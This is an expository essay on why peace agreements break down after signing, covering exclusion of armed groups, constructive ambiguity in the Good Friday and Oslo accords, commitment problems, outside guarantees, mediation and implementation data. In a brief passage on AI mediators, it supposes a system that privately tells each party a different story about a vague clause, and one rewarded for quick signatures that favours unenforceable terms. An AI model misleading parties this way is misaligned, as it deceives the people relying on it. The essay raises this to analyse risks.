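If excluded groups are dangerous, getting every armed group to sign seems sensible. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested this on 82 agreements from 40 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2004. Nilsson measured how long it took for signatories to resume fighting each other and, separately, for any of the warring parties to fight, whether or not they had signed. Fighting counted if it killed at least 25 people in a year.

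Leaving out one or more rebel groups raised the overall risk of fighting by 84%, but had no detectable effect on peace between the signatories. The signatories were no more likely to fight each other even when an excluded group was still at war with the government. Nilsson argues that this is because they knew which groups were missing when they signed and had allowed for it.

The two measures can give very different results for the same agreement. In 1991 the Colombian government made peace with a rebel group called the EPL. That peace lasted 13 years, but the country remained at war because the FARC and another group kept fighting.

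The 84% figure was no longer statistically significant when Nilsson controlled for the number of warring parties in a different way. Negotiators also choose whom to leave out, and they may leave out groups that are weak or would never have signed. Excluding a strong group that was willing to talk could therefore do more harm than the average suggests. An agreement that includes every group when it is signed may also not include every group later. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020), in *Fueling Factionalism?*, argue that peace talks deepen existing divisions inside rebel groups and make them more likely to split.

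Agreements also often leave out civilians. Nilsson (2012), in *Anchoring the Peace*, found that peace lasted longer when an agreement included civil society groups such as religious associations, women's organisations and trade unions. According to a summary by Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, 28 of 83 agreements included civil society, and the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories was 64% lower in those cases.

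It is less clear which kind of inclusion helps. Kane (2019), in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*, points out that Nilsson's measure combines taking part in the talks with having a role in carrying out the agreement. Cuhadar and Druckman (2024), in *Let the people speak!*, compared several kinds of inclusion across 50 agreements. Only inclusive commissions improved their prediction of durable peace, possibly because they keep civil society involved after the talks end.

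Inclusion can also backfire when people are consulted but have no power. Colombia's 2016 agreement set up rural development programmes for the areas worst hit by the war, and more than 220,000 people helped draw up 33,007 proposals. Bachmann (2025), in *Does citizen participation promote peace agreement implementation?*, surveyed 109 members of the groups that represented communities in one region. At the start of implementation, 69.4% had strongly believed the programme would meet their expectations for participation. By the time of the survey, more than three-quarters felt it had not.

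The groups were supposed to choose the projects, but mayors' offices controlled how the projects were carried out and could overrule the groups. In a separate survey, 46.3% of the region's residents named health as a priority and 6.3% named infrastructure. Most of the effort went into infrastructure, and health received 1.8% of the money. Some group members then held up meetings with complaints or stopped taking part.

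This region's experience suggests a risk for AI systems that can cheaply collect opinions from thousands of people. Being asked may make people more willing to accept an agreement at first, but more bitter later if nobody with authority acts on their answers. One region isn't enough to show how often this happens, and it doesn't refute Nilsson's average.

### One text, two agreements

Drafters can also win over reluctant voters by writing a clause that each side can read as it likes. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity.

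In the dispute over the valley, suppose A's voters insist on at least 70 square kilometres, while B's will let A have no more than 65. No border can satisfy both. So the treaty gives A "the greater part of the valley, subject to fair adjustment". A's voters expect to get 75 and B's voters expect A to get 60, and both countries ratify. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the agreements that each public thinks it is accepting, then

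$$x_A \in W_A \quad\text{and}\quad x_B \in W_B, \quad\text{although}\quad W_A \cap W_B = \varnothing.$$

The draft passes every test of acceptance, but the two countries will have the same argument again when surveyors arrive, because the surveyors can mark only one border. By then, one country may already have withdrawn its troops.

That delay can be worth having. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland between unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and republicans, who wanted a united Ireland. Many unionists refused to share power with Sinn Féin, the republican party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), as long as the IRA kept its weapons, but the IRA would not do anything that looked like surrender.

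The agreement committed the parties "to use any influence they may have" to bring about the disarmament of all paramilitary groups within two years of its approval by referendum. It did not require the IRA to disarm before Sinn Féin entered government, or specify what would happen if the IRA refused. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the unionist leader, David Trimble, a letter saying that disarmament should begin straight away. Sinn Féin could tell its supporters that it had promised only to use its influence. In Northern Ireland, 71% of voters voted for the agreement.

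The dispute continued as the agreement was implemented. The new government took office only in December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The IRA put its first weapons beyond use in October 2001, but the government collapsed again a year later, amid allegations of an IRA spy ring, and did not return until 2007. Independent monitors announced in September 2005 that the IRA had finished disarming, more than five years after the agreement's two-year deadline. By then Trimble's party had lost its lead among unionists to a party that had campaigned against the agreement.

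Those harms were serious, and critics of constructive ambiguity can fairly say that moderate politicians suffered most of them. But a clause that settled the order of events in 1998 would probably have driven out either the unionists or the republicans. The unclear clause gave the IRA seven years to get used to politics, and large-scale violence did not resume.

### Issues left for later

Negotiators can also leave a question out and promise to return to it. In September 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first of the Oslo Accords, which set up Palestinian self-government in parts of the occupied territories for a five-year interim period. The agreement postponed the hardest "final-status" issues, including Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements and borders, to talks that were to begin no later than the third year. The hope was that working together would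 build enough trust to make those talks easier.

The interim period ended in May 1999 without an agreement. The leaders tried and failed to settle the final-status issues at Camp David in July 2000. A Palestinian uprising, the second intifada, began that September.

Postponement did harm partly by giving each side time to change what they would later negotiate over. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. Ambiguity made the postponement worse. A follow-up agreement in 1995 barred either side from any step that would "change the status" of the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinians took this to rule out new settlement building, and Israel did not.

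It also gave spoilers years to act. In 1994, an Israeli settler killed 29 Palestinian worshippers in Hebron. Hamas carried out a series of suicide bombings, and in 1995 an Israeli opponent of the accords assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. Because the final terms were still open, anyone who wanted to prevent a compromise had good reason to keep attacking.

Defenders of the accords can reply that no better agreement was available in 1993. If the two sides could not settle Jerusalem and refugees after seven years of contact, they were unlikely to settle them at the start, and insisting on it might have prevented even mutual recognition. The violence and the changes of leadership might also have wrecked a more complete agreement. A single case is not enough to separate these causes.

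The Good Friday Agreement left the order of steps unclear, but it stated the goal of total disarmament and relied on an independent commission to verify it. The Oslo Accords left the goal itself open, and nobody could enforce a standstill in the meantime. IRA weapons were also about as hard to deal with in 2005 as in 1998, whereas each new Israeli settlement made the land harder to divide. Before leaving a clause vague or postponing an issue, a mediator should therefore work out whether anything either side could do in the meantime would make the issue harder to settle.

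It is uncertain whether AI mediators would produce such clauses more often than human mediators. The evidence on blandness from Low and colleagues and from Dong and colleagues is mixed, and it doesn't show what a system would write if its developers rewarded it for getting binding deals signed.

The way these systems choose drafts gives some reason for concern. The Habermas Machine, for example, predicts each person's ranking separately. If a mediator for binding disputes did the same, A's predicted approval would reflect A's reading of the valley clause and B's would reflect B's, and the calculation would not check whether the readings matched. A mediator that explains drafts in private could create this mismatch even with a clearer clause, by telling A that any adjustment to the border will be small and telling B that it will be large.

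## Why parties may break an agreement that served them when they signed

Suppose States A and B read every clause of a treaty the same way, their voters approve it, and each state gets more from the treaty than it could win by fighting. One may still break the treaty a few years later, because carrying it out can change what each side would gain by breaking it.

### When power shifts after signing

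War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why rational leaders would fail to reach one. Sometimes each side bluffs about its strength, much as Ana and Ben bluffed about their priorities. In other cases, the leaders can see a good bargain but can't convincingly promise to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

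Suppose A and B are in conflict over a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If A would win with probability $p$, fighting is worth $p - 0.1$ to A and $(1 - p) - 0.1$ to B. They agree on an equal split, and B disarms first.

| | A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B | Shares for A that neither side would fight over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
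| Before B disarms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| After B disarms | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

At first, the equal split is better than war for both. Once B has disarmed, A gets 0.5 by keeping the agreement and 0.7 by attacking. A may only need to threaten an attack, because B would now rather hand over another 0.2 than fight. B can foresee that disarming would leave it with 0.3 at most, while fighting now is worth 0.4, so it keeps its weapons. The two may then fight a war that neither wants, and A's assurances won't prevent it even if A is sincere when it gives them.

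An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it at every later stage, without an outside enforcer. Let $V_i^{\text{keep}}(t)$ be what party $i$ expects from date $t$ onwards if it complies, and $V_i^{\text{break}}(t)$ what it expects if it breaks the deal. The condition is

$$V_i^{\text{keep}}(t) \ge V_i^{\text{break}}(t) \quad \text{for every party } i \text{ and every later date } t.$$

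The requirement that a settlement give each party at least its no-deal value, $u_i(x) \ge d_i$, applies only on the day of signing. The equal split meets this requirement on that day.

A could try to compensate B in advance. Suppose the prize is a steady income, and B takes all of it until it disarms. After that, B can count on only 0.3 of each year's income. If the period before disarmament accounts for a share $w$ of the total value of the income, B does at least as well as by fighting now when

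$$w + 0.3(1 - w) \ge 0.4,$$

which means that $w$ must be at least one-seventh. A slow change in power therefore leaves room for compensation, and a sudden one may not. *War as a commitment problem* identifies large, rapid shifts of power as the common cause of several kinds of war, including conflicts over things that affect future bargaining strength. The hills in draft X are a good example. Once B has troops above A's villages, it is better placed to demand the port as well.

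### Civil wars and outside guarantees

Egypt and Israel both kept their armies after 1979, with a buffer zone between them, so either could have defended itself if the other had cheated. The two sides in a civil war usually have to merge or disband their armies, and so lose that protection. Walter (1997) argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that this is why only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states.

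In Walter's view, disarming gradually is still dangerous because each side eventually reaches a point where it can't defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack. Few groups will accept a plan that carries even a 5% chance of annihilation. New courts and a new army do little to reassure a group while its former enemies staff them.

An outside power can help by promising to protect both sides during the transition. Walter tested this on 41 civil wars, counting a settlement as a success if all the combatants had drafted it through real bargaining, it kept the opposition intact as a bargaining force, and it ended the war for at least five years. The weakest guarantee was a public promise to intervene, and the strongest was a force of at least 10,000 soldiers.

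| | Wars | Lasting settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiations without a guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No serious negotiations | 24 | 0 |

The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee were in Colombia and Yemen, where the opposing parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

Outsiders may guarantee the settlements that are most likely to last anyway. Walter replies that combatants often settled the political terms first and then held out for protection. In 1979, the guerrillas fighting white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. The guerrillas had to gather at known assembly points, where the government's forces could easily have attacked them. Robert Mugabe, one of the guerrilla leaders, later called the Commonwealth troops' presence there "really vital".

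The perfect record of guaranteed settlements is weaker than it looks. Two of the six were in Lebanon, in 1958 and 1976, and both involved very large foreign forces. Walter counted such forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, so the definition partly assumes the result. Historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, which makes it odd to count the 1976 agreement as a success. In Chad, by contrast, African states promised a peacekeeping force in 1979 that did not arrive on schedule, and Walter treated the settlement as having no guarantee. Without Lebanon, the record is four out of four, which fits the theory but is a very small sample.

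Among the 17 wars with negotiations, having a mediator made no detectable difference to the outcome. Walter suggests that mediators are only as effective as the guarantees their home states will offer. An AI mediator has no soldiers to send, so even an excellent draft may need someone else to make its promises believable.

### Disarming in turn

The order in which parties carry out an agreement can make their promises easier to believe. If A and B take turns disarming in small stages, A's chance of winning might never rise above 0.56. Attacking would then be worth at most 0.46 to A, less than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the agreement. But this works only if each side can see whether the other has disarmed.

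Mozambique's government and the rebel group Renamo made peace in October 1992, after a war that had killed up to a million people. Both sides gathered their soldiers in camps under United Nations supervision, and about 76,000 left military service. The agreement called for an election within a year, but the UN and the parties postponed it until October 1994, when most of the soldiers had gone home. The UN and the parties had seen UNITA, with its army largely intact, go back to war in Angola after losing an election there. Renamo also lost its election, but accepted the result. A smaller conflict began in 2013, more than 20 years after the agreement.

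The government and UNITA tried again with the Lusaka Protocol of November 1994. UNITA was to bring its fighters to camps, hand in their weapons and let some of them join the national army, while the government pulled back its own forces. UNITA registered about 70,000 people, but many were not real soldiers, and many of the weapons were old or useless. It kept experienced troops in reserve and bought arms with diamond money, and the government rearmed too. Full-scale war resumed in December 1998 and ended only after UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, died in 2002.

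The UN sent roughly 7,000 soldiers to each country, so the size of the force cannot explain the difference. Peacekeepers in Angola could count the people who arrived at the camps but not easily those who stayed away, and they had no mandate to fight either army. UNITA also had more to gain by breaking the agreement. Its diamonds could pay for another war, whereas Renamo had lost South Africa's backing and was receiving millions of dollars from foreign donors to become a political party. Savimbi's ambition may have mattered as much as any of these factors, and two cases are too few to separate the causes.

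Angola is also a reason for caution about Walter's result, because its peace lasted only four years despite thousands of foreign troops. Walter advised that peacekeepers help only when they are backed by a promise to use force.

### Why binding terms can be harder to agree

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a guarantee that makes an agreement more likely to last can also make it harder to reach. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different deal and holds out in the hope that the other will give in, though delay hurts them both. They then have to carry out the deal, and either can cheat for a while before the other responds.

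Let $z$ be one state's yearly benefit from the deal and $a$ its yearly benefit while it cheats undetected. Let $c$ be the yearly cost to that state if cooperation ends, $r$ the rate at which it discounts the future, and $\Delta$ the time before the other side can detect cheating and respond. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the state will keep the deal when

$$r\Delta \le \ln\!\left(\frac{a + c}{a - z}\right).$$

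For example, let $a = 5$, $c = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, with a total benefit of 1. A state that gets half the benefit will comply as long as the other side would catch it cheating within about 24 months. A state that gets a fifth will comply only if the other side would catch it within about 16 months. Unequal deals therefore need quicker monitoring, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose.

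States that care more about the future are more likely to keep a deal, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10% a year, and a dispute they don't settle at once lasts another year on average. At a discount rate of 5%, his formula gives two years.

Fearon argues that governments bargain hard because they expect the terms to bind them, and he finds some support for this in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. The theory is less clear when the parties can propose any compromise instead of choosing between two deals. Complicated issues and domestic politics also delay trade agreements.

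In the model, if neither side expects a deal to be enforceable, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, and either may concede at any time without meaning to comply. Quick acceptance is therefore an ambiguous measure, because it can come from parties who like the terms or from parties who don't expect to keep them. The Habermas Machine's group statements bound nobody, which may be one reason people found them easy to endorse. A developer who rewards a mediator for fast agreement could inadvertently favour unenforceable terms.

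### When the mediator's influence fades

A mediator with money or military power can make an agreement worth keeping for a time. In the earlier example, A gains 0.2 by attacking after B disarms. Foreign aid worth 0.25, which A would lose if it attacked, outweighs that gain. If the aid later falls to 0.1, A again has a reason to attack, although the agreement hasn't changed.

Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that mediators who used threats and rewards in international crises between 1918 and 2001 raised the chance of a formal agreement more than those who helped the sides communicate or suggested terms. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, found that mediation in crises from the same period helped the two sides find terms they could both accept, but that the agreement could be less durable once the mediator's influence waned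 and the sides' own demands changed.

*Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) gives Rwanda as the most dramatic example. Foreign governments pressed the parties to sign the Arusha Accords in 1993 and promised peacekeepers. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and Hutu extremists whom the accords had excluded committed genocide in 1994. In Aceh, an Indonesian province with a separatist rebellion, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari helped the two sides reach a lasting settlement although he had no power to reward or punish anyone. But the two sides already had strong reasons to stop fighting, including the 2004 tsunami.

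Other researchers dispute the general pattern. *Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021), by Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg, reanalysed Beardsley's evidence and found that peace was more stable after forceful mediation than after no mediation, although the advantage faded and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without threats or rewards made no apparent difference. In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley accepted that lighter mediation had done less for stability than he had first reported, but maintained that almost all of his original conclusions still had support.

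Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose 10% of unmediated agreements break down each year. For mediated agreements, the rate is 2% for the first three years, while the mediator is paying attention, and 12% after that. From the fourth year on, a mediated agreement is more likely to break down in a given year than an unmediated one. Yet after ten years, 38% of the mediated agreements would still be in force, compared with 35% of the others. Someone who looks at the yearly risk will conclude that mediation makes later breakdowns more likely, while someone who counts the surviving agreements will see a small benefit.

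Mediators also don't choose their cases at random. If they take the most bitter disputes, their agreements may fail more often than unmediated ones even when the mediation helped. Some of those disputes would never have reached an agreement without a mediator, so they would not appear among the unmediated agreements. If mediators prefer disputes that are nearly over, mediation will look more effective than it is. The same problem will affect any comparison of AI-mediated settlements with ordinary ones unless researchers assign the disputes at random.

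An AI mediator can also lose influence, even though it has no aid to withdraw. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of persuasion wear off.

### Peace without enforcement

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) gives a more hopeful result. It compares a mediator, who can only recommend a settlement, with an arbitrator, who can impose one if both sides have agreed to take part. It proves that, in its model, the mediator can prevent war just as often as the arbitrator.

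Suppose two countries dispute a prize of 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. War shrinks the prize to 70. A strong country takes all 70 from a weak one, and countries of equal strength get 35 each. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 52.5 from fighting, so it would refuse an equal split. Each country privately reports its strength, and the best procedures are as follows.

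| Reports | Arbitrator | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 62.5–37.5 | 70–30 in 62.5% of cases, 50–50 in the rest |
| Both strong | 50–50 in half of cases, war in the rest | 50–50 in half of cases, war in the rest |

A mediator could not get a strong country to accept 62.5, because the offer would reveal that its opponent was weak and that it could take 70 by fighting. So the mediator sometimes offers 70 and sometimes 50, which also averages 62.5. The offer of 50 works because strong opponents receive it too. A strong country that gets this offer can work out that its opponent is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Fighting is then worth

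$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 70 + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 35 = 50,$$

so it has nothing to gain by refusing.

The threat of war between two countries that both claim to be strong removes a weak country's incentive to lie, since it expects 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth. The mediator must therefore be willing to walk away from some disputes, knowing that war will follow. War breaks out 12.5% of the time with either the arbitrator or the mediator. If the countries told each other their strength directly, war would break out 20% of the time even under the best honest arrangement, because nobody could hide a weak country's report from its opponent.

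The mediator can match the arbitrator because the model ends when the two countries accept or refuse. In a real dispute, the strong country may discover a year later that its opponent was weak. It would then be getting 50 from an agreement when it could take 70 by force. Almost 19% of all disputes in the example would end up in this position. If all of those settlements broke down, war would eventually occur in about 31% of disputes, more than with direct talks. This estimate is rough, because countries that expected to learn the truth would bargain differently from the start. But it suggests that an arbitrator's power to enforce a settlement would matter after the signing, even if it made no difference before.

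The procedure is also delicate. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had people play a similar game, sometimes with a computer mediator that followed the best procedure. The participants knew its rules. They admitted weakness more often to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peace more often with the computer than without it.

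One reason is that a strong country offered 50 has the same expected payoff from accepting as from fighting. If one weak country in ten claims to be strong, a strong country offered 50 is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, which raises its expected payoff from fighting to about 50.3. It should then refuse the offer. Casella and colleagues found that participants' departures from the best strategy reduced each participant's payoff only slightly but caused a good deal of conflict.

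### What a test at signature misses

An AI system that tests its settlements only at signature would give the same score to a plan in which B disarms first and a plan in which both sides take turns. Both plans divide the prize equally and end with both sides disarmed. Testing the final position would not distinguish them either, because the danger arises in the months between signature and full disarmament. To detect that danger, the system would have to estimate what each party could gain by breaking the deal after each step, and how soon the other side would notice.

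Some of the evidence is in the draft, such as the order of steps, the date when foreign aid ends and inspectors' access. A system could check those details easily. Other evidence is harder to get. For example, neither UNITA's stated demands nor the text of the Lusaka Protocol would have shown how many soldiers UNITA could pay with its diamonds. A system would also need to estimate what a party is likely to learn after signing, and whether it would still want the agreement then. Building later incentives into a system's objective is a separate design problem.

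In most private disputes, courts act as an outside guarantor, which makes breaking an agreement less tempting. But a lawsuit can cost more than a small settlement is worth. One package in Hale and Gratch's experiment offered the buyer a full refund for returning the jersey. Once the buyer had mailed the jersey, the seller could keep both it and the money. A website that held the refund until the parcel arrived would remove the temptation, but the package would get the same score in the experiment with or without that safeguard.

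## What data on peace agreements show about signing and lasting

Researchers have tracked peace agreements for far longer than AI-drafted settlements. Kane cites Swedish researcher Stina Högbladh's count of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, mostly in civil wars. Only 58% stopped the violence for at least five years, though all 216 would have passed a test that checked only for signatures. Stowe similarly reports, in *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds*, that nearly four in ten agreements from the past 50 years failed within five years.

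A survival rate shows how often agreements fail but not why. To explain the failures, researchers have to combine several datasets to find out what the parties promised in each agreement, what they did afterwards and whether they fought again.

### What each dataset records

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records both peace agreements and deaths in fighting, so researchers can match each agreement with any later return to war. PA-X, a database at the University of Edinburgh, covers the agreements' texts in much more detail. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*, also code texts, but include deals the Uppsala list omits, such as Lebanon's 1989 Taif Agreement.

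Only the Peace Accords Matrix, a project of the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, tracks a wide range of promises year by year. *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012* (Joshi, Quinn and Regan, 2015) introduced its yearly scores. *PASS* (Williams, 2020) combined the Uppsala, PA-X and Matrix data. The table gives the size of the Uppsala list at that time.

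| Dataset | Agreements | What it records | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala | 324, from 1975 to 2018 | Whether the text contains each of 28 types of provision | Does fighting resume less often after agreements that include peacekeepers? |
| PA-X | Agreements since 1990, within and between states | About 225 features of the text | How many agreements mention women? |
| PAIC | 286, from 60 countries, 1989 to 2016 | 91 variables, including whether a promise is specific | Do agreements name the groups that will share power? |
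| Matrix | 34 comprehensive agreements in civil wars since 1989 | How far the parties have carried out 51 types of provision, for up to ten years | Did the parties keep their promises? |

PA-X and the Matrix both use scores from 0 to 3, which can mislead readers because the scores measure different things. A 3 for land reform in PA-X means that the text covers it in detail, while a 3 in the Matrix means that the parties have carried it out. The same agreement could therefore score 3 in PA-X and 0 in the Matrix.

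Fontana and colleagues distinguish "prescriptive" promises from "enabling" ones. A prescriptive promise sets a deadline, a definite outcome or verifiable steps. For example, the Taif Agreement gave Lebanon's parliament 108 seats, shared equally between Christians and Muslims. An enabling promise, such as a commitment to broad representation, states an intention but leaves the details open. A mediator could use this distinction to find the clauses in a draft that the parties are most likely to interpret differently.

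The Matrix covers only about 9% of the agreements on the Uppsala list, while PA-X covers about 84%. The Matrix includes only comprehensive agreements, meaning those for which the main warring parties negotiated over the main issues in the conflict. Most of what researchers know about implementation therefore comes from peace processes that had progressed unusually far.

### Scoring what the parties do

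Each year, the Matrix's researchers give every provision in an agreement a score of 0 if the parties have not started on it, 1 for minimal progress, 2 for intermediate progress and 3 if it is complete. If an agreement has $n$ provisions and provision $k$ has a score of $m_k(t)$ in year $t$, the aggregate implementation rate is

$$R(t) = \frac{100}{3n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k(t).$$

In September 1996, the Philippine government signed an agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), a Muslim separatist group on the southern island of Mindanao. The agreement had 24 provisions, each worth up to 3 points, so the highest possible total was 72. After one year it had 12 points, or 16.7% of the maximum.

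The parties could reach that figure by completing four provisions and ignoring the other 20, or by making a small start on 12. The formula also counts every provision equally, so releasing a few prisoners can raise the rate as much as creating a regional government. A party that cares mainly about one promise may consider an agreement broken even when its rate is well above half.

In Mindanao, one of the main promises was a vote on enlarging the autonomous area. The agreement set a two-year target, but the vote took place only in 2001, and most of the eligible provinces and cities refused to join. That November, as the MNLF's leader, Nur Misuari, was about to lose the governorship of the region, his followers attacked army posts and more than 100 people died. The previous year, the government had also fought a large campaign against the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which had split from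 the MNLF and had not signed the agreement.

### Implementation and renewed fighting

Joshi and Quinn (2015), in *Implementing the Peace*, tested whether agreements with higher implementation rates lead to longer peace. Fighting between the signatories resumed in 10 of the 34 cases they studied. In 11 cases, the government fought a group that had not signed. Implementation was the strongest predictor of lasting peace, and higher rates went with longer peace both between the signatories and between governments and groups that had not signed.

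Nilsson found that leaving out a rebel group did not make the signatories more likely to fight each other. An agreement can also affect groups that reject it, depending on what the signatories do next. Joshi and Quinn argue that implementation helps normalize relations between former enemies, deals with commitment problems and addresses the causes of the war. If a government reforms an abusive police force, for example, every rebel group may find it harder to recruit.

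Joshi, Quinn and Regan's dataset article similarly combined eight provisions on the army, police and related institutions into a measure of security reform. It found that carrying them out contributed to a long-term reduction in conflict, again with both signatories and outsiders. However, Kane cites a 2017 study by Aila Matanock that found no evidence that including broad security reform in an agreement made peace last longer. The results may differ because promising reform does little by itself, but the two studies also covered different agreements.

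Researchers usually test such claims with survival analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will end at a given time if it has lasted until then. A common version is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{-bR(t)},$$

where $h(t)$ is that risk, $h_0(t)$ is what the risk would be with no implementation, and $b$ measures how strongly implementation is linked to peace. To take an invented value, if $b$ were 0.03, an agreement with a rate of 70% would face about 30% of the risk of one with a rate of 30%.

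Many statisticians like to have about ten failures for each factor in a model, but here there were only ten breakdowns between signatories in total. Poverty, the length of the war, peacekeepers and the number of armed groups might also matter, and with so few cases, a model can't separate their effects with much confidence.

A more awkward problem is that an agreement has to survive to be carried out. Williams estimates that implementation rates rise by about 8 percentage points a year. Suppose every agreement gains 8 points a year until it fails, and failures happen by chance. An agreement that fails after two years would reach 16%, and one that lasts ten years would reach 80%. Anyone comparing the final rates would see a strong link between implementation and peace, even though implementation had no effect on how long the agreements lasted.

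Yearly scores make comparisons fairer because researchers can take agreements of the same age and see which ones later fail. However, the scores don't account for the parties' intentions. UNITA's poor record on demobilisation preceded the return to war in Angola, but its wish to be able to fight again probably caused both. A low implementation rate can therefore be a good predictor of failure even when raising it would not prevent that failure.

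I would not dismiss the link, though.

Kane describes a second study by Walter, which covered the 17 civil wars in which the two sides negotiated. It found that parties carried out their agreements as outside forces arrived and faltered as those forces left. Implementation therefore seems to depend partly on circumstances that others can change, not only on the signatories' original intentions.

### Which promises the parties keep

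Kane reports that Joshi and colleagues found that the parties fully implemented half of the provisions in comprehensive agreements signed between 1989 and 2012. They made minimal or no progress on another 28%, and the remaining 22% fell in between. Implementation differed greatly between types of provision.

| Level of implementation | Types of provision |
|---|---|
| Higher | Ceasefires, international verification, electoral and constitutional reform, prisoner releases, amnesties |
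| Middle | Transitional power-sharing governments, disarming fighters and returning them to civilian life |
| Lower | Military reform, police reform, dealing with paramilitary groups |
| Lowest | Media reform, territorial and economic power-sharing, human rights and judicial reform, help for refugees and displaced people |

Many promises in the top row are quick to carry out, and several benefit the people who negotiated them. An amnesty protects commanders, and a prisoner release brings back their men. Promises in the bottom row often take years, cost more and help people who took no part in the talks, such as refugees, who can't threaten to resume the war if nobody returns their houses.

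Transitional governments, outside guarantees and verification usually come in the first few years after signing. Work on truth commissions and the sharing of natural resources peaks only eight to ten years after signing, when foreign governments may have lost interest. An evaluation that stops after two years would miss most of this work and might underrate an agreement that was on schedule.

In the Chittagong Hill Tracts, in south-eastern Bangladesh, the promises in a peace agreement that take longer to carry out stalled. Several mostly Buddhist peoples live in the area, and around 1980 the government moved several hundred thousand Bengali settlers there, many onto land the local peoples regarded as theirs. Guerrillas fought the army for about two decades. In December 1997 their political party signed an accord that promised regional self-government, a commission to settle land disputes,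 the return of refugees and the removal of temporary army camps.

The rebels handed in their weapons in early 1998, and tens of thousands of refugees came back from India. But 20 years after the accord, the land commission had not resolved a single dispute, and many of the army camps were still there. At one point the government counted 48 of the accord's 72 clauses as fully implemented, while the former rebels' party counted 25.

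The signatories did not return to full-scale war, so a dataset that records only renewed fighting between them would count the accord as a success. But the accord did little for families who came home to find settlers on their fields. Rival local groups, including one that rejected the accord, have also fought each other. Low implementation does not always restart a war, but in this case the grievance over land that had helped cause the war remained.

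### The power-sharing puzzle

Negotiators often spend much of their time on who will get which ministry. Offering a rebel leader the vice-presidency is an obvious way to win a signature, because it gives something valuable to the person who signs. Yet most of the studies Kane reviews find no consistent link between sharing political office and how long peace lasts.

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie did much of the early work. They studied 38 civil war settlements reached between 1945 and 1998, and sorted power-sharing into four types:

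- **Political:** shares of government posts, vetoes or electoral rules that guarantee each group a voice.
- **Territorial:** self-government for a region.
- **Military:** places for former rebels in the army or police, or control of local forces.
- **Economic:** shares of the resources that the state controls.

A 2003 study found that settlements with more types of power-sharing were less likely to break down. In 2005 the same researchers examined each type separately and found that territorial and military sharing were each linked to longer peace, but political and economic sharing were not. This surprised them, because people often use "power-sharing" to mean only the division of political offices.

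Later studies had broadly similar results. Mukherjee (2006) found no effect from shared executive posts, proportional elections or proportional hiring in the civil service. Martin (2013) found no effect from shared executive posts or minority vetoes, though arrangements for the legislature had an effect in some models.

In a 2008 study of 83 peace agreements, Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson found that parties were more likely to carry out promises to share political power, such as ministries, than promises to share territorial or military power. Sharing political office had no significant effect on peace, but carrying out the territorial and military promises was associated with longer peace.

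Jarstad and Nilsson suggest that a government gives up little by sharing political offices, so sharing them is weak evidence that it means to keep the peace. It gives up more by letting former enemies command troops or run a province. Joshi and colleagues also found that parties were relatively likely to reverse power-sharing after they had begun it. A president would find it easier to dismiss a minister than a regional government with its own police.

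The earlier example of States A and B fits this explanation. B's chance of winning a war fell to 0.2 once it had disarmed, and giving its leader a ministry would not raise it. If B instead kept enough officers in a joint army to have a 0.4 chance, attacking would be worth 0.5 to A, no more than A gets by keeping the agreement. B would also have less reason to fear disarming.

But when Martin Ottmann and Johannes Vüllers tested the same idea in 2015, they found that keeping promises about political office did make peace last longer. Kane does not resolve the contradiction, and the usual finding may not hold in every case.

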